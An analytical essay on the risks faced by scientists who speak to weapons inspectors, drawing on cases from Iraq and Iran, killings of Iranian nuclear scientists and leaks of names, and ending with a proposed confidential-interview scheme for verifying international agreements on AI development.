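On 18 January 2003 the Iraqi scientist Faleh Hassan Hamza told reporters in Baghdad that an inspector had tried to persuade him to leave Iraq. Hamza ran the Al-Razi factory, which developed lasers for the military, and had worked for Iraq's atomic energy agency until 1994. Inspectors had just searched his house and copied thousands of documents. The IAEA report mentions papers on Iraq's old laser enrichment programme from a scientist's home, apparently his, so he probably knew things that interested the inspectors.

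In Hamza's account, carried by Dawn, the official from Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate left the room for three minutes. An American inspector then asked Hamza whether he was "seeking an alternative". She suggested that he could leave Iraq by pretending to take his wife abroad for diabetes treatment. He declined, and told the reporters that these were the methods of the mafia. He added that he would never go into exile, even if his own government instructed him to.

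Hamza may have meant every word, but he had good reasons to say it regardless of what he wanted. The official knew that he had been alone with an American for three minutes, so keeping quiet about the conversation would have been risky, and denouncing it in public was an easy way to protect himself. A scientist who had said yes would have been unlikely to call a press conference, so the offers that become public are probably the ones that scientists turned down.

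If Hamza's account is accurate, the offer was bad. He had three minutes to make a life-changing decision. The plan relied on a medical story that the government could check. Nothing in his account suggests that the inspector mentioned any relatives besides his wife or named a country that would take them. Resolution 1441 allowed the inspectors to invite him and his family openly. The secret plan and its false excuse made him look like a spy, which was dangerous in Baghdad.

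### Shahram Amiri's return to Iran

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian specialist in measuring radiation, disappeared in 2009 while on a pilgrimage to Mecca. A year later, after the release of videos with contradictory accounts of what had happened, he appeared at the Pakistani embassy in Washington and asked to go home.

According to Firstpost, American officials said he had come to the United States freely and that the CIA had paid him $5 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, though he left without the money. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said he was free to go. A press account quoted by Snopes (2016) adds that he had been a CIA source while still in Iran. The agency thought he was increasingly likely to be caught, so it offered to get him out and give him a new identity. He settled near Tucson, Arizona, under a resettlement programme for foreign spies.

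IBTimes UK's *Executed scientist was under 'psychological pressure' to reveal Iran's nuclear secrets* reports that Amiri said the CIA had kidnapped him and put him under intense psychological pressure to reveal secrets. Both sides had reasons to lie. Amiri could hardly say he had defected when he was going back to Iran, and American officials would hardly admit to a kidnapping. The American version better explains how he could walk into an embassy and fly home.

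Amiri had left his young son behind. According to Snopes, he believed his estranged wife would never leave Iran, so he went alone, missed the boy immediately and began calling home. Iranian intelligence then put pressure on the family and, by one account, threatened to harm his son. The family later told an interviewer that they "had been taken hostage" a month before he returned. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016) notes that nobody has established whether he went back willingly or because of a threat. Either way, if he had left Iran by choice, his son is the most likely reason he returned.

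Officials met Shahram Amiri with flowers in Tehran in July 2010, according to The Jordan Times. Accounts differ on whether Iran detained him that year or in 2011. A court convicted him of spying after a secret trial, and the Supreme Court upheld the death sentence. Iran executed him on 3 August 2016. His mother said the process had been unfair, according to Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist* (2016). A judiciary spokesman said he had given "vital information about the country to the enemy", according to Fortune (2016). That accusation is hard to reconcile with his welcome at the airport.

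Amiri was an intelligence source, so Iran had a stronger case for calling him a spy than it would have against someone who answered an inspector's questions. But a scientist whom inspectors interviewed abroad would be open to the same pressure if they had a child at home. The CIA could keep Amiri fairly safe in Arizona, but it could do almost nothing for his son in Iran.

### Does leaving make a scientist candid?

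Supporters of interviews abroad argue that scientists will say what they know once the host state can no longer hurt them. The argument needs four premises:

1. The scientist freely agrees to go.
2. Every relative whom the host state might harm can leave as well.
3. The state that takes them in keeps its word.
4. The offer does not buy the testimony.

It is difficult for scientists to consent freely under a government like Saddam's, which could order a scientist to refuse or send him abroad with a prepared story. Washington also applied pressure. Time reported that the Council would treat Iraqi interference with the interviews as a possible trigger for military action, but inspectors could not easily distinguish interference from a scientist's own wish to stay at home.

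One reply is to send everyone on a long list abroad. Boarding the plane would then reveal nothing about anyone's loyalty, and each scientist could decide in private, after leaving, whether to talk and whether to stay. This would work well for people who secretly want to leave. But it would also force people like Hamza to go, if he meant what he said, and that comes close to the abduction Blix had ruled out. A milder version would require the host state to issue travel papers to everyone on the list and let each person decline. The government would still see who travelled, so the first few to accept would need many others to go too, or they would stand out.

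Relatives are a more serious difficulty. Training material from PNNL, an American national laboratory, quotes a veteran of the IAEA's work in Iraq who was never a great supporter of interviews abroad. He thought that scientists would leave "their whole family behind" and be no freer to speak. Resolution 1441 did allow families to travel, so the objection is weak if it is about a wife and children. It is much stronger for parents, brothers and cousins, because the inspected state can put pressure on a scientist by threatening a single relative who stays behind.

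Suppose a scientist has 12 relatives he could not bear to see hurt, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being able and willing to leave. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 12 go is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. Families usually decide such things together, so the real odds may be better, but they fall sharply if a parent is sick or a wife is estranged.

Incomplete protection can still change a scientist's mind. Threatening a cousin probably gives a government less of a hold than threatening a child, so in many cases moving the closest relatives seems to remove much of the danger. But only the scientist can say which relatives matter. Inspectors should ask for a list of them before the scientist commits to anything, and should not go ahead if someone on it cannot leave. This rule can also leave a scientist in danger. Under it, Amiri would have stayed in Iran, where the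 CIA already thought he might be caught.

The third premise depends on a government that the inspectorate does not control. Under the 2003 bill, a scientist could have disclosed everything he knew and still been waiting for the Attorney General to decide whether he could stay. The way the United States treated Iraqi scientists after the invasion would not have reassured him. A state can answer this objection by settling the terms in advance, as the IAEA did with its asylum guarantees, and by granting permanent residence on arrival, but this makes it harder to remove someone who turns out to have lied.

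The remaining objection is that asylum is a reward for testimony. A visa that depends on having valuable information gives people who have none a reason to invent some. Curveball, the source of the false story about mobile germ factories, had asylum in Germany. The 2003 bill required information to be "reliable", but the officials judging its reliability worked for a government that was already convinced Iraq had weapons. They might well have judged an Iraqi unreliable for truthfully saying that his colleagues had destroyed everything in 1991.

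Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors take 100 scientists abroad, 10 of whom know about a hidden laboratory. If visas depend on having something to report, all 10 report the laboratory, but 20 per cent of the other 90 make something up. That gives 10 true reports and 18 false ones, so only about 36 per cent are true. If everyone gets a visa whatever they say, perhaps only six of the 10 report the laboratory, but only 2 per cent of the other 90 make something up. About 77 per cent of the reports are then true.

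The better choice depends on how easily inspectors can check a report. If they can visit the alleged laboratory the next morning, they should accept the false reports to get the 10 true ones. If the story is about trucks that could be anywhere, false reports do much more damage. Defenders of conditional visas can fairly reply that conscience alone may not get people to talk, and that interviewers can compare accounts and catch some of the liars. But a state can also require honest answers without making the visa depend on how useful they are. The 1992 Act required no answers at all, because Congress thought keeping weapons scientists away from hostile governments was enough reason to grant the visas.

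Unconditional visas are harder for a host state to accept. Iraq could have called a programme open to all its weapons scientists a plan to strip the country of its experts, and the American experts who backed the 2002 bill had listed that loss among the bill's benefits.

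## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists and the exposure of names

The American experts who wanted to resettle Iraqi scientists hoped to deprive Iraq of their skills. In Iran, attackers have pursued a similar goal by killing scientists, and Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of giving away the scientists' names. The attackers chose most of their victims for their work or presumed knowledge. Nobody has produced public evidence that a scientist was killed for answering an inspector's questions. But even a scientist who tells inspectors nothing could be killed if the meeting reveals his or her name to a foreign intelligence service.

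### The attacks since 2010

A bomb killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi in January 2010. Later that year Majid Shahriari died in another attack and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) reports that gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad outside his daughter's kindergarten in July 2011. Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, who was 32, died in a bombing on 11 January 2012. After a long lull, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear programme, in November 2020.

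Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the early attacks. The United States denied involvement, and Israel did not confirm any. In June 2025, during its 12-day war with Iran, Israel announced that it was killing scientists. Israel's military (IDF, 2025) described the first nine killed as "significant knowledge centers" with decades of experience in developing nuclear weapons.

The Israeli military eventually named eleven of the scientists killed. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, added eight more from Iranian media in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. It linked all eleven on the Israeli list to SPND, an Iranian defence research organisation that Western governments accuse of preserving the skills needed for a nuclear bomb, but found no such link for the other eight. One of those eight, a specialist in artificial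 intelligence, may have died only because a building across from his home exploded.

Many relatives also died. One of the eight was Tahereh Taheri, a chemical engineer whose husband was apparently the target. A strike on 13 June killed the 17-year-old son of Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, an explosives expert, according to a report collected by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Seddighi Saber survived that attack, but another killed him 11 days later. Scientists in Iraq feared that the government would deliberately punish their families. An airstrike on an apartment can kill anyone at home, so the harm to relatives (H₂ in the earlier inequality) can be large even if the attacker is not targeting them.

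The killings resumed when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed SPND's head, Hossein Jabal Amelian. *Before winding down the war*, by Salem and Shalev, reports that another strike in late March killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, who ran SPND's research. It also describes the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist who had left little public trace beyond a few research papers. On 15 June, Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

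An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets included laboratory staff and "the ranks that could replace them". So a scientist who had never worked on a weapon could still be a target. Rezaeinejad may be an early example. Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists* describes him as an electronics graduate student with no role in the nuclear programme, though an Israeli intelligence publication claimed, without confirmation, that he was working on a nuclear detonator.

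### Had any of the victims met inspectors?

Iran's deputy UN ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, told the Security Council in January 2012 that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, and that UN agencies might therefore have leaked information about him. An IAEA spokeswoman replied, "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." The Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* reports both statements.

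Both accounts could be true. Israel Hayom's *Iran hints at UN involvement in scientist's killing* connects Ahmadi-Roshan with the enrichment plant at Natanz, which inspectors visited regularly. An inspector could have met him there without recording his name. But a brief meeting on a plant tour is very different from an interview about secret weapons work, and Al Habib offered no evidence that anyone passed on what the inspectors learned.

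Asghar Hashemitabar, an expert in measuring detonations, died in June 2025. Iran had told the IAEA that he worked in the nuclear programme but would be "off limits" to questioning, according to a December 2011 Associated Press report quoted by the Institute. Inspectors knew his name but apparently never had the chance to question him.

Abbasi-Davani had official dealings with the IAEA as head of Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2011 to 2013. But the first attempt on his life came before he took that job, so those dealings cannot explain it.

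The only public evidence that a victim met inspectors outside such official business therefore concerns one disputed meeting. Other meetings may have gone unreported, because an inspectorate that keeps its interviews confidential will not disclose them after a killing.

### Names in IAEA reports

Iranian officials often speak of leaks in general, but a scientist's name can become public in several ways, most simply when the inspectorate publishes it.

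In November 2011 the IAEA published a report on Iran's suspected weapons work. Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the agency's director general that releasing scientists' names had made them targets for Israeli and American intelligence and had broken the IAEA's rules. According to Kreider and Momtaz, the report named one scientist as involved in the programme and referred to researchers at three universities without naming them. The IAEA declined to comment on whether it had put anyone at risk.

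The dates seriously weaken Soltanieh's charge. Alimohammadi, Shahriari and Rezaeinejad were already dead when the report came out, and Abbasi-Davani had already survived his attack. Ahmadi-Roshan was killed two months later, but the IAEA said it had never released his name. An earlier document could have exposed one of them, but Soltanieh's complaint was about this report.

Soltanieh had a stronger case when he complained about security. According to The Jewish Chronicle, much of the report had reached Western media before its release, and he threatened to seek damages from the IAEA for any injury to people in Iran. The agency still has trouble keeping its reports confidential. On 13 November 2026 it circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states, and the Associated Press saw it the same day. A scientist named in such a report would be unwise to assume that the name will stay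 secret.

Hashemitabar's case is probably the best example of a name leaking through the IAEA's dealings with Iran. Iran identified him to the agency, and the press had published his name by 19 December 2011. The headline attributed the story to diplomats, so the leak may have come from a member state rather than an inspector. Israel killed him 13 years later, by which time the US Treasury had also published his name and employer.

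### Names on sanctions lists

Sanctions lists are public so that banks and exporters know whom to avoid, and they also describe what each person does. The UN Security Council listed Abbasi-Davani in 2007 as a senior scientist at the Ministry of Defence who was associated with the Institute of Applied Physics, and someone tried to kill him three years later.

In his speech, Al Habib mentioned the sanctions list and IAEA interviews as likely sources for the killers. The list could have drawn attention to Abbasi-Davani, but Ahmadi-Roshan was not on it. The Security Council decides who is on the list, so even if the list led to the attack on Abbasi-Davani, the inspectors would not have been responsible.

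The United States had sanctioned seven of the eleven victims on the Israeli list, five of them in 2019, according to the Institute's biographies. It sanctioned Seddighi Saber in May 2025, identifying him as head of a group that worked on explosives for SPND. Israel killed him the following month.

A German newspaper had already published his name in April 2012, citing intelligence sources and describing his part in a suspected weapons experiment. Damning as the timing looks, Israel hardly needed the American announcement to identify him, though it may have confirmed that he still mattered.

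Three of the other four had published scientific papers with Shahriari, who died in 2010. The fourth, Ali Bakouei, had represented Iranian science in Russia and chaired international conferences in Minsk. Ten of the eleven held university posts. Anyone with access to a library could have found these people, but would have needed other information to know which professors had worked on a bomb.

### Alleged leaks by inspectors

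In 2011 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that Iran's investigations had shown that the IAEA gave scientists' names to Israel. After Ahmadi-Roshan's death, a foreign ministry spokesman said that people who had come to Iran "under the pretext" of inspecting nuclear sites had identified scientists and passed their names to terrorist groups, according to a Press TV report quoted by the blog emptywheel. IAEA officials dismissed the allegations.

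In June 2025, Iran claimed to have captured an archive of Israeli papers. A source in Iranian intelligence told the Fars news agency that the papers showed the IAEA had passed confidential letters to Israel. Fars also alleged that the IAEA had disclosed the names of scientists who were later murdered, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The story appeared three days before Israel attacked Iran.

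The first documents that Iran published did not support this. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that they were mainly personal correspondence by Israel's envoy to the IAEA and did not appear to deal directly with Rafael Grossi, the agency's head. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in them. Both outlets are Israeli, but Iran had good reason to publish its best document first. If it had a letter containing scientists' names, it could have embarrassed the IAEA and Israel at once by publishing it.

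Iran accused the IAEA of giving Israel information for its attacks on nuclear sites. Grossi dismissed the accusations as "lies" in November 2025, The Jerusalem Post reports, and said the sites were already well known. That is a reasonable answer about a large enrichment plant, but it does not cover the names of people who worked there.

Iran's evidence that an inspector leaked names is weak and the claim is unproven, but it could still be true. Iraqi intelligence reportedly recruited informants among UN inspectors in the 1990s, and Israeli intelligence could presumably try the same.

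### Names Israel found for itself

Israel had good sources of its own, including a large archive on Iran's former nuclear weapons project, known as Amad, which its agents took from Tehran in 2018. The archive includes meeting minutes that list those present. It places several of the eleven at technical meetings in 2000 and 2003, and one photograph shows the physicist Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi at a test of X-ray equipment.

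Israel has targeted and tracked Iranian nuclear scientists without needing help from the IAEA. For the 2025 operation, Israeli analysts listed the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran, cut the list to about a dozen, and compiled a dossier on each man, according to an account carried by Jewish World Review. The think tank FDD (2026) reports that Israel also said it had tracked nuclear scientists to a secret site northeast of Tehran, which it bombed in 2026.

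Information also flowed from intelligence services to the inspectors. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) explains that since the 1990s the IAEA has relied increasingly on information from others, including secret intelligence from member states. Israel shared much of the Amad archive with the agency. So when a scientist's name appears in both IAEA and Israeli files, Israel may well have had it first.

An intelligence service that passes a name to inspectors can learn from how they use it. If the inspectors ask to meet that person and the host state refuses, the refusal suggests that the person is real and important. Hibbs argues that when the IAEA uses intelligence, governments will cooperate with it only if they trust it to handle the information properly. He wrote this soon after someone leaked a suspected Iranian weapons document to the press, apparently to influence diplomacy.

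### What would show that exposure caused a death

An inspectorate is to blame for a killing only if the killer received information that came from it and the attack would have been less likely without that information. Finding the victim's name in the inspectorate's files does not prove either condition. If Israel would have chosen the same man from the Amad archive anyway, a leak from the IAEA would be a serious breach of trust but would not have caused his death.

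The best proof would be an Israeli target file that cites an IAEA document. A shared mistake would be almost as good. If Iran gave an invented middle name for a scientist only to the IAEA, and the same name appeared in an Israeli dossier, the information must have passed through the IAEA, though a member state with access to the agency's papers could have supplied it. Even then, someone would have to show that the information affected the choice of target or helped the attackers reach the scientist.

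Without such a document, investigators could compare scientists. Let q₁ be the chance that a scientist known to the inspectors is killed, and q₀ the chance for an equally important scientist whom they do not know. If exposure never protects anyone, the chance that it caused a particular exposed scientist's death is

(q₁ − q₀) / q₁

In an invented example, the inspectors had met 40 of the 100 scientists on Israel's long list. Attackers killed six of those 40 (15 per cent) and six of the other 60 (10 per cent). The formula gives (15 − 10) / 15, so exposure would explain about a third of the deaths among those who had met inspectors.

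With so few deaths, though, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The scientists who met inspectors would probably also be more important than those who did not, because inspectors ask to see senior weapons scientists for the same reason that Israel wants to kill them. A simple comparison would therefore make the inspectors look guilty even if they had leaked nothing. A fair one would need to match scientists by seniority and expertise. Iran could supply much of the data, because it knows who has met inspectors and who has died.

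### Lists as target lists

Inspectors need names, and Iraq had to give them lists of its weapons staff. Iran's experience shows why a host state might refuse to hand over such a list even if it has nothing to hide.

A list of people inspectors want to interview can be more dangerous than a full staff list, because the inspectors have already narrowed the search for key scientists. Suppose a country has 3,000 nuclear staff, of whom 12 understand how to build a weapon. A foreign service that picked a name at random from the full list would have a 0.4 per cent chance of finding one of the 12. If inspectors asked to interview 30 people, including 10 of the 12, anyone who obtained that request and picked a name at random would have a 33 per cent chance.

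This matters less if the attacker has already done the analysis, as Israel had, and more if the attacker is a poorly informed government or an armed group. The danger also depends on what an inspectorate writes next to a name. A staff directory shows where someone works, while an interview request with detailed questions suggests what the person knows.

A government can also publish a list as a threat. In September 2025 Iranian state television showed the names and identity cards of people it said worked on Israel's nuclear programme. The intelligence minister said Iran had identified 189 scientists and senior officials, according to Iran International. During the June war, Israel had used social media to warn a much larger group of Iranian scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. People with relevant skills in either country now have a reason to keep their names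 off any list, including one held by inspectors.

### Do the killings stop weapons programmes?

If killing scientists reliably stopped weapons programmes, governments would be hard to dissuade from doing it, and inspectorates would have to plan for many more attacks. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, the political scientists Jordan and Whitlark have gathered data on nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

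By one count, at least four countries have targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union have carried out others. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq. Some targets were foreigners. In 1980, Israeli intelligence allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, to warn Europeans who were helping Iraq.

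Jordan and Whitlark conclude that killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more. Scientists who are killed may become martyrs, increasing support for the government. In Iran, thousands of other people may have relevant expertise.

Their dataset is a better guide to how often states do this than to how well it works. It groups the capture of German physicists at the end of the Second World War with a car bomb in Tehran. Many attributions rest on allegation, because the attackers usually stay silent, and even the number of deaths is uncertain. Jordan and Whitlark count ten Iranian scientists killed between 2007 and June 2025, whereas the Institute counts six before the June war. Above all, governments choose to attack the programmes that worry them most, often while also using sanctions, sabotage and bombs. A programme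 may therefore survive because it was unusually strong, or fail because of something other than the killings.

The Institute argues that June 2025 differed from earlier campaigns, in which attackers killed one or two people at a time and Iran could manage the losses. In the June war, Israel killed much of a generation at once. Nine of the eleven on its list had worked on Amad. Six knew about explosives or how to set them off at many points simultaneously, and four were experts on the device that starts the chain reaction. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive. The Institute reasons that only a few people in such a secretive programme would have understood how all the parts fitted together.

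That account of lost skill is plausible, but the Institute's own evidence also suggests how Iran might recover. The eleven were 60 years old on average, and most had spent many years teaching. The Institute says that Abbasi-Davani and his former colleagues meant to recruit from universities for secret work. The professors' former students still have the knowledge they were taught, though one who is good at neutron physics may have no idea how to assemble a bomb.

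Israeli and Iranian officials predictably disagree about how much the deaths set back Iran's nuclear programme. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said they had set it back by "quite a number of years", according to Dawn. An Iranian official said hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, acknowledged that filling the gap would take time.

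The same disagreement arose over the 2026 war. In May, the Institute judged the strikes and deaths a major setback to weapons work, according to *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). Nicole Grajewski, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran still had enough uranium and knowledge to build a simple bomb within one to two years if it decided to.

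The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because the Institute mostly describes Iran's capability, whereas Jordan and Whitlark also consider what its leaders want. A country can lose its best bomb designers and become more determined to have a bomb. The deaths probably made a sophisticated weapon harder to build, but there is little reason to think they removed the risk. The damage is also difficult to measure, because inspectors have lost sight of the uranium and the sites where Iran might be rebuilding.

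### What the killings do to inspections

Tobey (2012) argued in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* that killing scientists has modest benefits at best and could make a covert programme harder for inspectors to monitor.

The most direct reason is that inspectors cannot interview dead scientists. If the Institute is right that only a few people understood the whole programme, those were also the people who could have explained it to them. If someone had killed Rihab Taha and her staff in 2002, outsiders might never have learned where they dumped Iraq's anthrax. The killings in Iran may have slowed any future weapons work while making it harder to establish what happened to the earlier programme.

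The killings also give a host state a respectable reason to hide surviving scientists from inspectors. Iran had declared Hashemitabar off limits by the end of 2011, after three scientists had died in less than two years. It may have wanted to protect him, conceal what he knew, or both. When the IAEA prepared to visit in January 2012, it was unclear whether Iran would let inspectors interview officials the agency suspected of running weapons work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Covert bombing kills another Iranian nuclear scientist*.

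A government whose physicists have been killed has a reason to keep the survivors away from inspectors whether or not it has a secret programme. Inspectors can therefore infer less from a refusal to allow interviews, as they could in Iraq when frightened scientists refused to be interviewed.

Since June 2025, inspectors have lost access to some nuclear sites as well as interviews. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let the IAEA into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed that month. Western powers accuse Iran of "stonewalling". In the latest quarter, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. It cannot verify what happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that inspectors had been due to visit on the day the war began.

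The killings are probably not the main cause of the loss of monitoring, and Iran might well have shut the inspectors out even if the bombs had hit only buildings. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety during the war, and Iran's stated reasons for keeping them away concern military threats. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, particularly on nuclear facilities. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's envoy said that holding his country responsible for the loss of monitoring meant blaming the victim. Grossi has argued that Iran cannot use the attacks as an excuse forever.

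The deaths have become part of Iran's dispute with the IAEA. In August 2025, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded that the agency condemn the killing of scientists. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Grossi had already condemned armed attacks on nuclear facilities, telling the Security Council that they should never take place. It would make sense for an inspectorate to condemn the killing of people it needs to interview at least as plainly.

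Iranians who might talk to inspectors also have to fear their own government. Iran hanged Hossein Pedaran in September 2026 after convicting him of spying for Israel. Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026) reports that, according to the judiciary, he had revealed missile sites and given Israel personal information about military staff. A month earlier, Iran had executed Omid Behzad and Pouria Safoot for allegedly sending details of military and security sites to Israeli intelligence. Ynet's *Iran executes 2 men accused of spying for Mossad* (2026) notes that nobody could independently verify the charges.

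These three men were accused of offences involving military secrets, not of speaking to the IAEA. Shahram Amiri's fate would be a more relevant warning for a nuclear scientist, though he too had dealt with an intelligence service. But Iran has accused the IAEA of working for Israel, so a scientist cannot assume that Iranian courts would treat a candid interview differently from espionage.

Foreign offers of money make that distinction even harder to prove. Israel promised rewards and safety to informants during the 2025 war. In 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA that also stressed the need for confidentiality. An Iranian scientist who spent an hour alone with an inspector would now have to persuade his government that he had not sold the same information to the United States.

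## Keeping secret who said what

Protecting scientists through secrecy requires no visas or salaries, but it is harder than it looks. A scientist who talks to inspectors has three things to hide: the contact (that the meeting took place), the content (what the scientist said) and the source (that something the inspectors know or do came from this scientist).

An inspectorate can keep one of these secret while the others become known. When UNMOVIC finally held private interviews in Iraq, no official could hear what was said, but the government knew who had gone and for how long. Whoever shot the Iraqi scientist within hours of his meeting with the Survey Group probably knew about the meeting and didn't need to know what he had said.

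A government can identify a source even if it doesn't know about the contact. An engineer might slip inspectors a note about a cellar that only she and her manager have ever entered. Nobody sees her do it, and nobody outside the inspectorate reads the note. But if the inspectors go into the cellar the next morning, her government has only two suspects, and her manager will know that she was the source.

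An inspectorate's report that quotes an unnamed engineer can also reveal what was said without revealing who said it, although a colleague may recognise the phrasing. And a scientist can suffer for a disclosure that somebody else made, which is one reason Iraqis may have wanted a minder as a witness to what they said.

### Sending everyone

One way to hide a contact is to make it compulsory for everybody. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose this for agreements that limit large-scale AI development, meaning work that occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Encrypted messages are little use to an employee who sits under a camera or whose computer the employer has tampered with, so they want employees to visit inspectors in person. Pieced together from their text and footnotes, the scheme works like this:

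1. The inspectorate secures a building, perhaps a small office near the laboratory.
2. The host state regularly sends the relevant employees there. Inspectors check that these are the right people by looking at their publications and social media and by testing whether they know what someone in their job should know.
3. Every visit lasts equally long, whether or not the employee has anything to report.
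4. On a computer that the laboratory has loaded, the employee reads what the laboratory has declared about his or her own work, such as training code or the division of computing power between projects. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
5. The employee answers narrow questions that both sides agreed in advance, and can say whether the declarations are true.
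6. The employee goes back to work. The laboratory can ask its staff whether the inspectors pressed them for anything outside the agreed limits.

When an employer sends the whole department, no employee has volunteered, which removes the choice that made private interviews so dangerous in Iraq. Visits of equal length matter for the same reason. If most people leave after 20 minutes and one stays for two hours, anyone watching the door may suspect that person of giving the inspectors information.

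The rule about equal visits takes a lot of time to follow, though. Interviewing 200 employees for half an hour each takes 100 hours. Someone with a complicated story might need two hours, and then either all 200 must stay that long or the inspectors must break the rule by asking that person back.

Asking people back is risky unless the inspectors plan it well. Suppose they recall the informant and 19 others picked at random from the rest of the 200. This hides the informant fairly well. But if they need to see the informant again and pick another 19 at random, the two lists will share fewer than three names on average, including the informant's. The inspectors should therefore recall the same 20 people every time.

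Baker and colleagues expect the scheme to work because large AI projects involve so many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for the first version of Gemini. Those lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers, suppliers' staff and others who would also notice an undeclared data centre. A state that held back its best-informed employees, or sent impostors, would have to trust everyone it did send to keep quiet about it.

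A state could get round this by confining a violation to a small group of well-vetted people and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is unclear whether rewards, asylum or a culture that favours whistleblowing would overcome a determined effort to keep such a group loyal. Members who visit the inspectors can lie, and if the members stay away, the inspectors depend on someone outside the group having noticed something.

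Small groups are a bigger problem for an agreement that bans certain research than for one that limits giant training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a high-end AI chip, to come up with about half of those innovations. A handful of researchers could do that kind of work in a back room. Good ideas often fail at larger scale, so the researchers would eventually need more chips and probably more colleagues, but by then they might already have made the forbidden discovery.

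AI companies are also automating their own research, which leaves fewer people who know what a laboratory is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train the AI systems that do this work to report violations. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses too.

The scheme also relies on the inspectorate to keep its own files safe. Baker and colleagues ask for strong internal procedures, which is sensible but may not reassure an employee who has heard Iran's unproven allegations that the IAEA leaked scientists' names. Laboratory staff can't check who reads the inspectors' notes, even though they can see that every visit lasts half an hour.

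### What an inspection gives away

Suppose one of the 200 employees reports a hidden cluster of chips, and inspectors turn up there the following week. The host state cannot tell from the visits who reported it, because every employee made one, and nobody overheard the conversation. But if only four of the 200 knew about the cluster, the state can narrow its suspects to those four.

The anonymity set is the group of people who, as far as the host state can tell, could each have given a piece of information. Here it has four members, and interviewing another 1,000 people who had never heard of the cluster would not enlarge it. If only a tip from one of the four could have led the inspectors there, the state would see a 25 per cent chance that any given member was the informant.

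A careful state could make the set smaller still by telling each of the four a slightly different address and waiting to see where the inspectors go. Inspectors can try to make it larger by finding a second source for the same fact, such as purchase records or a satellite image. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification, including security features in the chips, sensors attached to them and national intelligence agencies, and any of these might have detected a hidden cluster. If inspectors never explain why they chose a site, the host state is left to wonder about all of them. But the chips could be gone by the time inspectors find a second source.

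A more dependable method is to inspect some sites for no reason. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any quarter that someone gives inspectors a tip about a particular site, and that they always act on it. If there is no tip, they inspect the site anyway with a probability of 20 per cent. When inspectors arrive, the chance that a tip sent them is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.05 / 0.24

or about 21 per cent. Split between the four people who knew, that is about 5 per cent each.

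The cover comes from inspections that will mostly be fruitless. For every 100 sites, the inspectors make five visits because of tips and 19 without one, so they do almost five times as much work as they would by following tips alone. More cover costs more:

| Chance of inspecting without a tip | Inspections per 100 sites | Chance that a tip prompted an inspection | Chance for each of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
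| 0% | 5 | 100% | 25% |
| 5% | 10 | 51% | 13% |
| 20% | 24 | 21% | 5% |
| 47% | 50 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 100 | 5% | 1.25% |

Inspectors will find violations that nobody reported on some of the extra visits, and the visits may deter other violations, so the money is not all wasted. But each visit also disrupts a laboratory and gives the host state another chance to complain about spying.

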